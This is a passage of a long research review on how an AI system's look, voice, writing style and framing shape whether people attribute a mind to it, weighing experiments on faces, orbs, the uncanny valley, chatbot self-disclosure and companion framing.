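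Later research gives more examples of how little form people need. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of experiments on robot movement, reports that even a single particle can look alive if it moves along a path and speeds up. *ELEGNT* (2025), a paper on expressive movement for robots that don't look human, mentions that people can tell what someone is doing, and even recognise individuals, from a few moving points of light. Viewers who recognised someone were picking up real information from the movement, but an observer could mistake this for imagination. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* also points out that many researchers kept using the original film, so studies of social movement have a narrower base than their number suggests.

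Simple robots can have similar effects. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026) describes several experiments with robots that don't look human. An abstract robotic object conveyed friendly or unfriendly signals when people first encountered it. In a reaction-time test, people seemed to automatically interpret an abstract robot's movement as a social cue. Another robotic object, which did little more than lean and direct its gaze, affected how two people in conversation judged each other.

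Designers had chosen these movements to convey something, as Heider and Simmel had with their triangles. The movements show that an abstract design can seem social, but its plainness may have contributed very little to that effect. An orb that pulses at a steady rate gives users much less to interpret than one that leans towards them as they speak, hesitates, and then speeds up. This fits the first view fairly easily, since hesitation and attention are humanlike behaviour. An advocate of projection would need to show that users see more in the leaning orb than in a detailed face that moves in equivalent ways.

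### What "projecting more" can mean

The projection view is hard to test partly because its supporters could be claiming any of three things about sparse designs: that users attribute more mind to them on average, that users differ more from one another in the mind they imagine, or that each user imagines a mind closer to what that user wants.

Suppose ten people rate how much an AI system can feel, on a scale from 1 to 7. With a photographic face, all ten give it 4. With an orb, the ratings are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, so four people think the system feels little or nothing and four think it feels a great deal. A researcher who compares only the averages will miss this split and report that the design made no difference, because both designs average 4.

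The ratings alone can't show whether people saw what they wanted in the orb. If everyone who rated it 6 or 7 had hoped for a companion, and everyone who rated it 1 or 2 had wanted only a tool, users' wishes would seem to be shaping what they saw. If the high ratings came equally from people who wanted a companion and people who wanted a tool, the orb would simply be confusing.

Researchers have tested the claim about averages most often, and the results mostly go against it. The experiments with face displays, eyes and morphed faces gave no sign that leaving out humanlike detail made people imagine more. Researchers have given the claim about variety much less attention, because in most experiments they compare averages and treat disagreement between participants as noise. To test the claim about wishes, they would need to ask people what they wanted from an AI system, randomly assign them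 to a sparse or a detailed design, and measure how closely the mind they saw matched what they wanted. None of the experiments on faces, eyes or moving shapes did this.

### A conversation partner with a simple face

One result seems to favour sparse designs on average. In a 2003 article, the communication researchers Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca reported that people felt more social presence with a partner who had a simple, less humanlike face than with one who had a more human face or no picture at all. This result is hard to rely on, because Nowak's doctoral thesis reports the opposite from an experiment with the same design, which is almost certainly the same experiment.

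In *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars*, Nowak (2000) had 134 students introduce themselves to a partner through a microphone and headphones. The students expected that they might later work with this partner on an internet scavenger hunt with a $100 prize. The partner was always the same recording of a woman reading a script about her internet skills. Some students saw a computer-animated woman's face in a virtual meeting room, some saw an odd face with little more than eyes and a mouth, and some saw only the room.

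Nowak told half of the students that their partner was a student at another university and the other half that it was a computer program. None of the ratings differed significantly between the two groups. Afterwards, 28 students said they had doubted that the partner was human or was there in real time, including 18 who had been told it was a student. Excluding all 28 did not change the results. In other experiments, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues found that people in virtual reality felt more social presence when they believed their partner was a person, so Nowak's result doesn't show that the belief never matters.

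The students rated copresence, a concept close to social presence that here meant how involved and attentive the partner seemed. The average total was 33.5 for the simple face, 38.8 for the woman's face and 38.4 for no picture. Nowak concluded in the thesis that the simple face made the partner seem less present, less likeable and less credible.

The direction of the scale may explain the contradiction. In the questionnaire at the back of the thesis, 1 stands for "strongly agree" and 5 for "strongly disagree", so a low total on statements such as "my partner was willing to listen to me" could mean high copresence. The satisfaction scores also suggest that low totals were favorable. The three groups averaged between 16.8 and 19.4 on a ten-item scale with a minimum total of 10. If high totals meant satisfaction, participants would have been very dissatisfied with a partner whose script was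 written to impress, which seems unlikely.

However, the thesis also reports a positive correlation of 0.46 between the partner's copresence and the feeling of being inside the virtual room, which was rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). If low copresence scores meant high copresence, people who felt more present in the room would have found their partner less present, which seems unlikely. The published version is probably right, but a finding whose direction is this uncertain shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats the experiment.

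The thesis also allows a rough test of the claim about variety, and this test does not depend on which way the scale ran. If a sparse design led students to imagine very different partners, their ratings should have been more spread out. The standard deviation, which measures spread, was 9.8 for the partner's copresence with the simple face, 9.5 with the woman's face and 9.5 with no picture. For liking, it was 6.7, 6.5 and 6.1. Students who saw no picture had the most to imagine, but their ratings varied no more than the other students' ratings. Nowak also compared how far ratings fell from the neutral midpoint and found no significant differences.

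This is only modest evidence against greater variety. Everyone had already learned a good deal about the partner from a woman's voice and a detailed script, as people do from the words of a text-only chatbot. And because the questions were about presence and liking, people could give similar answers while imagining quite different minds.

Nowak and Biocca explained the published result by proposing that the more human face raised expectations which the partner then failed to meet. The thesis suggested that the opposite result arose because students who saw no picture had imagined a human being, so only the odd face clashed with what they expected. Neither explanation is that people saw more in the simple face because they filled in its missing details. The thesis does appeal to imagination, but only for students who saw no face.

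### Opening up to a less realistic partner

People also support sparse designs by citing the finding that users disclose more about themselves to less realistic partners. In a 2006 experiment, Bailenson and colleagues had pairs of people talk by videoconference, by voice alone, or through an "emotibox", an on-screen box whose colour, shape and orientation changed with the other person's facial expressions. People disclosed the least by videoconference.

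The emotibox is about the closest thing in these experiments to an AI system's orb. People reported less copresence with it than with video or voice, and they were worst at identifying the other person's emotions. Copresence matters most for projection, because people who were filling in the missing face should have felt that somebody was there. A simpler explanation for the extra disclosure is that it's easier to say something embarrassing when nobody seems to be watching.

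Everyone in this experiment also knew that they were talking to another person, so nobody had to decide whether the box had a mind. Half of Nowak's students were told the same about their partner. Someone who imagines a stranger's face behind a box is filling in the details of a mind they already know exists. A user of an AI system would have to imagine the mind as well, so evidence about how people imagine a human partner may not apply.

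A person who confides in a bare text box may do so because they see no mind in it. How much users disclose is therefore a poor measure of how much mind they attribute to a plain interface, although it is still relevant to safety concerns such as privacy and dependence.

### Whether lonely users fill in more

Loneliness is the most plausible reason users would see the mind they want. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tested this part of their three-factor theory with Scott Akalis in 2008, and found that lonelier people attributed more humanlike qualities to gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up to switch it off.

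Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci found the same relationship between loneliness and anthropomorphism in 2016, in a larger sample of 178 people. They also showed that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced their tendency to anthropomorphise. This is better evidence that the need for company plays a causal role, because the researchers changed how connected people felt instead of only measuring their loneliness. However, anxiety about closeness and abandonment predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. Someone who has many friends but constantly fears losing them might therefore be more inclined to see a mind in a machine than someone who is content living alone.

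These experiments give good reason to expect lonely users to see more mind in an AI system than other users do, whatever its design. For the projection view to be right, loneliness must also make a bigger difference when the design is sparse. The experiments don't test this because they compare people rather than designs.

Suppose lonely users rate an orb's capacity to feel at 4 and a photographic face's at 5, while other users rate them at 2 and 4.5. Loneliness raises the orb's rating by two points and the face's by only half a point, as the projection view would predict. Both groups still see more feeling in the face, as the first view would predict. Replacing the face with the orb would lower the rating by one point among lonely users and by 2.5 points among the others.

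The pattern could also be reversed if lonely people find a detailed face a better substitute for company than an orb. Replacing the face would then help the loneliest people most. To find out which is true, researchers would have to vary the design and measure loneliness in the same experiment, which neither the 2008 study nor its 2016 replication did.

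## The view that the match between look and behaviour decides

On the third view, a system's look leads users to expect certain things of it, and their judgement depends on whether its behaviour fits, so a given look has no fixed effect. Supporters of the first two views disagree about whether humanlike detail makes users see more mind or less, but both groups expect a given look to shift users' judgement in one direction.

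Someone who sees a photographic image of a woman of about forty will probably expect her to follow a joke, remember yesterday's conversation and pause before answering a painful question. If the system does none of this, the user rates it lower, perhaps lower than a system with no picture. Someone who sees an orb expects much less, so an ordinary helpful answer can be a pleasant surprise. Nowak and Biocca explained their published result this way.

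Suppose users expect an ability of 8 out of 10 from the photograph and 3 from the orb, and the system behind both performs at 6. If users raise or lower their rating from 6 by half the gap between performance and expectation, the orb scores 7.5 and the photograph 5. But expectations can also influence what people notice. If ratings are instead halfway between expectation and performance, the photograph scores 7 and the orb 4.5. A researcher who collects only the final ratings can explain either result by expectations. A proper test would ask people what they expect before the system has done anything, and none of the experiments below did this separately for each look.

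A system can also break expectations by exceeding them. An orb that tells a user it dreads being switched off goes far beyond what most people expect of an orb. It should earn extra credit by the first sum above, but it may well disturb the user instead. Research on the uncanny valley raises this possibility.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori drew a graph of how warmly people would respond to increasingly human-like figures. The curve rises from industrial robots to a first peak, drops into the "uncanny valley" where figures look almost but not quite human, and rises again towards figures that nobody could tell from a real person. Mori also thought movement would exaggerate the curve. He based this on personal experience and conjecture, and researchers began testing it seriously only decades later.

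Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated real robots, in person or in pictures and videos. All the studies used the same questionnaire, which has one scale for how humanlike a robot seems and another for how likeable it is. Across 131 ratings, likeability rose with human-likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the scale but never fell.

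This doesn't count against Mori, because hardly any of the robots were humanlike enough to fall into the uncanny valley. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median score for human-likeness was 2.61, and there were almost no scores above 3.5. A third of the ratings were of one robot, the small humanoid Nao. Mara and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the uncanny valley. Human-likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in likeability between samples, so it had little influence even on the rising part of the curve.

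Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, covered the missing region by including computer-generated characters, distorted photographs and blends of human and artificial faces. Across 72 studies, they found a large valley, with an average effect of about one standard deviation (1.01). Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that weaker results went unpublished. Removing the least precise 27% of the effects lowered the average to 0.68, which is still substantial.

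The average combines the two sides of the valley, but the difference between them matters to a designer choosing between a simple face and a nearly human one. Diel and colleagues also measured each side separately. People preferred real humans to the imperfect copies at the bottom of the valley by 1.34 standard deviations, but they preferred clearly artificial figures to those copies by only 0.64, about half as much.

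Both meta-analyses are mainly about liking and unease. A user can find a face creepy and still think there is a mind behind it, and one explanation of the uncanny valley is that the face is creepy because it seems to have a mind.

### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner proposed that humanlike machines disturb people because they seem able to feel. Their first evidence came from videos of the robot Kaspar. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw its face rated their unease at 1.77, and people who saw its wiring from behind rated theirs at 1.32. The more experience people attributed to the robot, the more uneasy they felt, but their unease had no clear relation to the agency they attributed to it. But both averages are close to "not at all", and some viewers may have attributed feelings to the robot because it had unsettled them.

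Gray and Wegner's second experiment varied perceived mind directly, without a robot. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer. One group was told only that it was very powerful, another that it could plan ahead and control itself, and a third that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Unease averaged 1.22 for the powerful computer, 1.36 for the planning one and 3.27 for the feeling one. In a third experiment, a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear made people more uneasy (2.88) than a normal man (1.88) or one who could not plan (1.98).

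Gray and Wegner concluded that people see feeling as essential to humans and foreign to machines, and that they are unsettled by a human who seems to lack it or a machine that seems to have it. This is a version of the expectation account in which people's expectations come from the category, human or machine, rather than from a particular face. Gray and Wegner suggested that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving too.

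One of Gray and Wegner's own checks fits this explanation poorly, because the 28 people who rated typical computers and humans saw as wide a gap in agency as in experience. A computer that plans ahead should therefore also have broken expectations. Gray and Wegner suggest that people's questionnaire answers can differ from their deeper, emotional expectations, which is possible but hard to check. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found that planning does have some effect. In their online experiments with written descriptions, people found robots that could feel the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan, and then robots that were mere tools.

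Giving people only a written description to react to may exaggerate its effect. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes a 2024 challenge by Karl MacDorman, who compared results across many studies and found that a machine's appearance often affected eeriness more than the feelings that researchers had ascribed to it. A written description had a negligible effect once people could also see the machine. MacDorman still expected perceived mind to matter for AI without a body, and to matter more as AI advanced.

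### The same words beside a device and beside a photograph

Jang and colleagues varied both the look and the apparent feelings of an AI counsellor called Cure to find out how the two combine. In a short online chat, 193 Korean university students talked with Cure about academic stress, relationships and time management. Half of the students saw a stock photograph of a woman beside the messages, and half saw a picture of a faceless robotic device.

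Cure made the same points to everyone but disclosed different amounts about itself. With no self-disclosure, it stated as a fact that high expectations often hold people back. At the low level, it said that students it had counselled had felt overwhelmed and frustrated by such expectations. At the high level, it said, "I have also felt held back by high expectations."

The students then rated Cure from 1 to 7. The average ratings are adjusted for how much agency and experience each student attributed to AI counsellors in general before the chat.

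| Rating | Picture | No disclosure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Intimacy | Photograph | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |
| Trust | Device | 4.12 | 4.37 | 3.60 |
| Trust | Photograph | 3.19 | 3.83 | 4.26 |
| Anthropomorphism | Device | 3.13 | 4.24 | 3.26 |
| Anthropomorphism | Photograph | 2.65 | 3.28 | 3.34 |

Moving from low to high disclosure lowered intimacy by 0.76 points for the device and raised it by 0.76 for the photograph, so the two changes cancel out when averaged across the pictures. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of disclosure depends on the picture. Jang and colleagues also found significant interactions for trust, social presence and how authentic Cure seemed.

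The trust ratings, which measured confidence in Cure's ability as a counsellor, fit the third view especially well. Students trusted Cure more when look and behaviour matched (4.12 for the device with plain facts, 4.26 for the photograph with personal feelings) than when they clashed (3.60 for the device with personal feelings, 3.19 for the photograph with plain facts). They did not find Cure's remarks less appropriate in any one combination, so they weren't simply objecting to a counsellor who overshared.

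More surprisingly, students overall rated the device as more anthropomorphic than the photograph, by 3.54 to 3.09, which is the reverse of what the first view predicts. The ratings came from five items, such as whether Cure seemed fake or natural, machinelike or humanlike, and unconscious or conscious. The expectation account could explain this result, because students may have found Cure's chat artificial if they compared it with a real woman but natural for a machine. A simpler possibility is that the photograph scored lower because it was a stock image and looked like one.

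Most of this difference comes from the students who saw the device with low disclosure. Ratings for the two pictures did not differ significantly in the other two conditions. The low-disclosure device group produced the most striking results, but it is also the least reliable part of the experiment, because Jang and colleagues excluded 21 of its 52 members. They had reason to be suspicious, since an unusual number of responses had arrived within a short period, from people whose answers before the chat differed systematically from everyone else's.

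Even when the low-disclosure conditions are excluded, claims of personal feeling helped the photograph far more than the device. Between no disclosure and high disclosure, intimacy rose by 0.20 for the device and by 1.21 for the photograph, while trust fell by 0.52 for the device and rose by 1.07 for the photograph. But excluding those conditions shrinks the device's lead in anthropomorphism from 0.45 to 0.20 and removes the peak at low disclosure that reminded Jang and colleagues of the uncanny valley. They had not preregistered the study, and although they predicted that the picture would change the effect of disclosure, they did not predict how.

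High disclosure also differed from low disclosure in plausibility, not only in depth. A counselling program could plausibly pass on what students had told it, but not have struggled with high expectations itself. Students who saw that claim beside a picture of a device may have found it obviously false. Jang and colleagues measured neither unease nor suspicion of deceit, so they can't distinguish this reaction from discomfort at a machine that seems to feel.

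How much feeling the students saw in Cure is also unclear. After the chat they rated whether it seemed to have real emotions, but Jang and colleagues reported those answers only as part of an average score for social presence. In a separate check, 41 other adults read all three kinds of script and attributed more experience to Cure as the disclosure deepened, from 3.24 to 3.78 to 4.34. The students who saw the device may likewise have perceived more feeling and liked Cure less for it, or they may not have believed in the feeling at all. Either would fit the lower ratings, but they are opposite results for mind attribution.

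Finally, the students replied by pressing buttons with prewritten answers, so Cure never misunderstood anyone, forgot anything or gave a reply that didn't fit. The experiment therefore tests emotional claims that suit or contradict a picture. It can't show what happens when a humanlike system turns out to be less able than it looks.

### Where mismatch made no difference

Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, looked for a similar interaction between a face's appearance and its behaviour but did not find one. They blended a robot's head with a man's face to make two images, one 80% human and the other 20% human. In each trial, a face looked left or right, and the participant then identified a letter that appeared on one side of the screen. For some participants, the letter appeared on the side the face had looked towards in 80% of trials. For the rest, it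 did so in only half of trials, so the gaze did not predict where the letter would appear.

The 63 people in the analysis responded faster when the letter appeared where the face had looked. They were 26 milliseconds faster with the reliable gaze and 15 with the random one, and this advantage did not depend on which face they saw. Their ratings of whether the face had a mind depended mostly on its looks. On an eight-point scale, they gave the more human face 6.18 and the more mechanical one 3.14 before the task, and 5.29 and 3.63 after it. The combination of look and behaviour had no significant effect on the speed advantage or the mind ratings. Its effect on the mind ratings was close to significant (p = 0.06), but it was equally close before the task, when participants had not yet seen how either face behaved.

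Participants may not have perceived a mismatch, because Abubshait and Wiese treated reliable gaze as a sign of a mind and random gaze as a sign of a machine, whereas many people expect machines to be more predictable. Abubshait and Wiese also warn that their question probably measured how much a face looked like something with a mind, not whether people believed it had one. The change over time may be more informative. The gap between the faces' ratings shrank from about 3.0 points to 1.7 after 160 trials with each face, which suggests that looks matter less as people become familiar with a face, although people who answer the same question twice may also drift towards the middle of the scale.

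A voice that doesn't suit a body is easier to notice. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed about 800 people a three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker with a ring of lights or a humanoid robot with glowing eyes and mouth. It had an old text-to-speech voice, a newer AI-generated voice, a real man's voice, or the man's voice edited to sound robotic. The researchers left the edited voice out of their main analysis because viewers complained that it was unclear or unpleasant.

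The old synthetic voice did not worsen ratings of the humanoid robot more than those of the speaker on any of seven measures, which included anthropomorphism, likeability and two kinds of trust. It should have done so if people dislike a mismatch between look and voice. A more human voice raised anthropomorphism by about the same amount for the robot and the speaker.

Viewers rated the speaker as slightly more anthropomorphic than the robot, much as the students in the counselling experiment did with the device. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that the robot's body raised expectations that the robot then failed to meet, while the speaker did about what people expect of a speaker. But using a real human voice did not close the gap, which suggests that the voice was not what disappointed viewers. They may have expected more of the robot's face or movements, or they may just have disliked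 this robot. Haresamudram and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found the opposite, with people anthropomorphising talking robots more than voice-only assistants.

Neither the body nor the voice affected trust in the main analysis, and typical trust ratings were 5 or 6 out of 7. Otto booked the holiday successfully in every video, so viewers could not rate a humanlike system lower for failing.

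Mismatch made a difference when a machine claimed to have feelings, but not when its gaze was unreliable or its voice didn't suit its body. People may care more about contradictions over what kind of thing is speaking than about uneven performance. That would agree with Gray and Wegner, but the contrast depends heavily on one experiment that used only one photograph and one picture of a device.

### A fluent model behind an orb and behind a realistic face

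A current language model writes far better than most people would expect from an orb. On this view, users should therefore credit it with more intelligence and planning than if they had expected a person. Haresamudram and colleagues mention a study of banking chatbots that points this way. People saw highly intelligent chatbots without a body as more humanlike than highly intelligent ones with a badly designed appearance.

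The same words from a realistic face would only meet users' expectations, and users would notice where it fell short, such as lips slightly out of sync with the speech, a fixed smile during bad news, or no memory of last week's conversation. Better animation and memory would remove these faults, and the realistic face might then rank above the orb. The orb could also lose its advantage through familiarity, since people who talk to one every day will stop being surprised that it is articulate. Unlike the first two views, this one allows the ranking of designs to change as the technology and its users change.

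Statements about feelings should follow a different pattern. In the example of the failed interview, "I'm sorry, that sounds discouraging" is mild enough to suit either design. But if the model added that it had once been turned down for a job and had taken weeks to recover, the third view predicts that users would feel less close to the orb and closer to the photographic woman. Jang and colleagues warn that a human appearance may make claims of emotion credible when there is no emotion behind them.

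The third view makes no clear prediction for a bare text box, which has no look for the words to match or contradict. Some users may imagine a person typing and others a machine, and a confession of feeling would fit a person but clash with a machine. Jang and colleagues did not test a condition without a picture, and they leave open which of their two patterns it would follow.

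## The view that words, voice and description outweigh the picture

On the fourth view, the picture hardly matters. People learn what others think and feel mostly by talking to them, so a machine that gives fluent, relevant answers will seem to have a mind whether a photograph, an orb or nothing appears beside its words. A warm voice can strengthen the impression, as can introducing the machine as a companion. Supporters would expect users to react in nearly the same way to "I'm sorry, that sounds discouraging" in every version of the failed-interview example, but quite differently to "Interview unsuccessful. Select questions for review."

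The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that conversation alone is enough to make people see a mind, which studies of text-only systems can show. The second is that a picture adds little once there is a conversation. Few researchers have tested this second claim, which requires varying both the picture and the words in the same experiment.

### Seeing a mind in plain text

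The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the best-known early chatbot, at MIT in the 1960s. Users typed on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, which typed its replies on the same machine. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looked for a keyword, cut the sentence up around it and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. It could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without holding any information about unhappiness. When it found no keyword, it could use an all-purpose remark. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user mentions being depressed and ELIZA types that it is sorry to hear it, much as the modern chatbot does about the job interview.

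Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes ELIZA's designer, Weizenbaum, as saying that some people were "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. In the 1970s he wrote that even very short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. These are one person's observations, without figures or a comparison group, but they suggest that people can attribute a mind to a program without a picture.

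Weizenbaum's explanation is close to the projection view. He gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and Weizenbaum thought they protected their sense of being understood by crediting the program with knowledge, insight and reasoning. ELIZA's replies were sparse, and users filled the gaps. The program also worked best when users were first told to type to it as they would talk to a psychiatrist, so a description also shaped how they saw it.

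A current language model leaves users much less to fill in. In 2023, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans about ChatGPT. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated it from 1 (certain it was not conscious) to 100 (certain it was). A third rated it as not conscious at all, and the other 67% allowed at least some possibility that it was.

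In *Is AI conscious?* (2024), the University of Waterloo announced these results with the claim that "Most people say yes". This is an exaggeration, because the two thirds includes people who chose as little as 2 out of 100. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to another 410 Americans about a year later. This time 57% chose a number above 1, so most people were unwilling to rule consciousness out, but the median answer was 6, which is far from believing in it.

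Colombatto said the 2024 results showed that a conversation alone can lead people to see a mind in something that looks and works very differently from them. The survey found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. But the researchers did not vary how much people used it, and people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may use it more. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Colombatto and colleagues cite, in which as few as three answers from language models led people to attribute more mental capacities to them.

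### Three quarters said "conscious", but almost nobody brought it up

In the first of two studies reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language, then rated it on five-point scales. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Afterward, 90% rated it as at least somewhat intelligent, 78% as empathetic, 75% as conscious and 68% as humanlike.

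The 75% figure reflects a stricter standard than the 67% from the American survey, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues counted only people who chose one of the top two points on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 100, that would be a rating above about 60. Half of the people in the 2024 follow-up answered 6 or less, so fewer than half could have met that standard.

Several things could explain the gap. People in the ten-country study had just had a conversation, and this explanation favours the fourth view. They also came from more varied places. The chatbot's average rating for human-likeness was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The wording of the questions also differed, since "conscious" can mean little more than alert and responsive, whereas the American question was about conscious experiences.

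The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words anything that made them feel they were, or were not, talking to a human. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, 22% how fast it replied and 18% how authentic it seemed. Only 9% mentioned intelligence, 5% empathy and fewer than 0.5% consciousness. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues concluded that people anthropomorphise a chatbot mainly because of how it writes, presents itself and builds a relationship, and not because they perceive uniquely human qualities in it.

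The answers support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The researchers asked for reasons, and users cannot observe consciousness, so people who believed the chatbot was conscious could have talked only about its timing and phrasing. Many of the 75% may also never have considered whether it was conscious until they read the questionnaire. In their second study, the researchers made the chatbot's style more humanlike, which raised ratings of its human-likeness but not of its consciousness.

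Other research suggests that particular kinds of remark do more than fluency to make an AI seem conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a language model seemed more conscious in passages where it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion than in passages where it displayed knowledge. However, the same cue could raise one person's rating and lower another's. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a self-reflective remark. It also cites the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own self-awareness.

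Text is much better at conveying agency than experience. In the 2024 follow-up, ChatGPT's average rating was 59 out of 100 for ten capacities such as planning, reasoning and memory, but only 12 for ten feelings such as fear, happiness and guilt. If a picture adds anything to a fluent conversation, it probably increases perceived experience, because those ratings have the most room to rise. The morphing surveys are consistent with this, since a human face raised ratings of emotion more than ratings of cognitive skill.

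### A photograph, a name and a writing style

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of picture and words. In the study, 1,256 people, nearly all of them Americans, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot's picture was either a photograph of a man or an image of a computer, and its name was either David or a code such as "bot#156". It wrote either in a friendly way, with small talk, or in a distant, procedural way. The friendly version also differed in non-verbal details, such as how long the chatbot appeared to think before replying. Each person used one of the eight possible combinations, assigned at random.

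Participants then used four seven-point items to rate how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The table shows the average rating for each version of a cue across all versions of the other two cues.

| Cue | Humanlike version | Machinelike version | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 | 0.934 |

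Reani and colleagues call communication the key lever and describe the photograph's effect as smaller and borderline. The name alone had no effect. The fourth view predicts this order, and the experiment was large.

The experiment doesn't establish that writing style matters more than the photograph, even though style ranked higher. The two effects differ by only 0.09 points, and a rough calculation from the published test statistics puts the margin of error for that difference at about 0.25 points either way. The experiment is still good evidence that style matters, and weaker evidence that the photograph does.

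All these effects are also small. The eight designs together accounted for 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found the chatbot, so nearly all of it came from differences between people or from chance. People who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted it more, but none of the three cues had a significant effect on trust. This may be because some people are more inclined than others both to see a machine as humanlike and to trust it.

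Two comparisons between particular designs complicate the ranking further. The chatbot with the photograph, human name and friendly style scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machinelike one, and 0.65 points higher than one with the same photograph and name that wrote like a machine. Adding a human face and name to machinelike writing therefore didn't raise the score. The score was 0.08 points lower with them, a difference far too small to mean anything.

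So friendly writing added 0.65 points when paired with the photograph and human name. Since the overall average was 0.29, it must have added only about 0.17 points on average in the other three combinations, assuming groups of similar size. Reani and colleagues did not report a test of this pattern, and it could be chance. But it resembles the counselling experiment, in which personal disclosures made students feel closer to a chatbot with a woman's photograph but had little effect when the chatbot had a picture of a device. If the pattern is real, designers can't predict the combined effect of a picture and a writing style by adding their separate effects, which is closer to the third view than to the fourth.

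### Voice against text

In four experiments in *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016), people judged whether a person or a computer had created a piece of writing. They were more likely to say a person when they heard someone speak the words than when they read them. Watching someone perform the words in a silent, subtitled video did not have this effect, although the video showed a face and a moving body. The effect of voice disappeared when the speaker left out the natural changes in pace and intonation.

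This is the best evidence that one cue can outweigh another, because the words stayed the same and the visual cue was a real person rather than a thumbnail. Two of the experiments described earlier fit it fairly well. Viewers found the travel assistant Otto more humanlike with a human voice, whether the voice came from a speaker or a robot. In Nowak's thesis, students who heard the same recorded woman rated her presence almost identically whether they saw an animated woman's face or no picture. Ratings differed for the odd, simple face, so a picture could still make a difference if it was strange enough.

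However, Schroeder and Epley asked who had created the words, which is a different question from whether a machine can think or feel. ChatGPT's users know that a machine is writing to them. A human-sounding voice could make the machine seem more capable of feeling even if it doesn't change that belief.

The voice results are also debatable as evidence for plain design. Listeners can infer a speaker's apparent sex, rough age, accent and mood from a natural voice, often more precisely than from a cartoon face. An orb that talks like a sympathetic woman of forty is therefore quite expressively specific, even without a face. The first view, that humanlike detail makes people see more mind, can explain why such a voice has an effect. The results challenge only the narrower idea that the face is the detail that matters.

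### Machines, tools and companions

People usually hear about an AI system before they use it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of what they hear in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialised knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. The machine video explained that language models generate text by predicting the next word. The tool video suggested uses such as summarising a document. The companion video presented language models as social partners that might be able to connect with people. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

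The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 in the other groups to 2.76. Ratings of cognitive capacities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and those of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15, both by 0.53 points. Ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, stayed close to the minimum. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had referred to, which suggests that people were not just repeating what it had told them. But 2.15 is still a low rating for emotional capacities, so even after hearing that a language model could be a companion, people on the whole doubted that it felt anything.

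Participants who watched the machine video, a five-minute explanation of next-word prediction, attributed about as much mind to language models as people who had watched nothing. Weizenbaum's claim that a program's "magic crumbles away" once someone explains in plain language how it works would have predicted lower ratings. Perhaps the emotion ratings had little room to fall, since they were low in both groups, but the cognition ratings were fairly high and didn't fall either.

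Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new participants and found the same effect of the companion video. This time people also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta, whose answers were often wrong or contradictory. Among those who watched the companion video, people who had used Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 for people who had not yet seen any answers. The video's effect fits the view that words matter, but the lower rating suggests that an introduction loses some of its influence once people see the system at work.

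Participants' final answers agreed with those of the model, Theta, about 75% of the time, and none of the videos, including the companion video, significantly changed that overall rate. However, people who had watched the machine video followed contradictory answers less often than the others.

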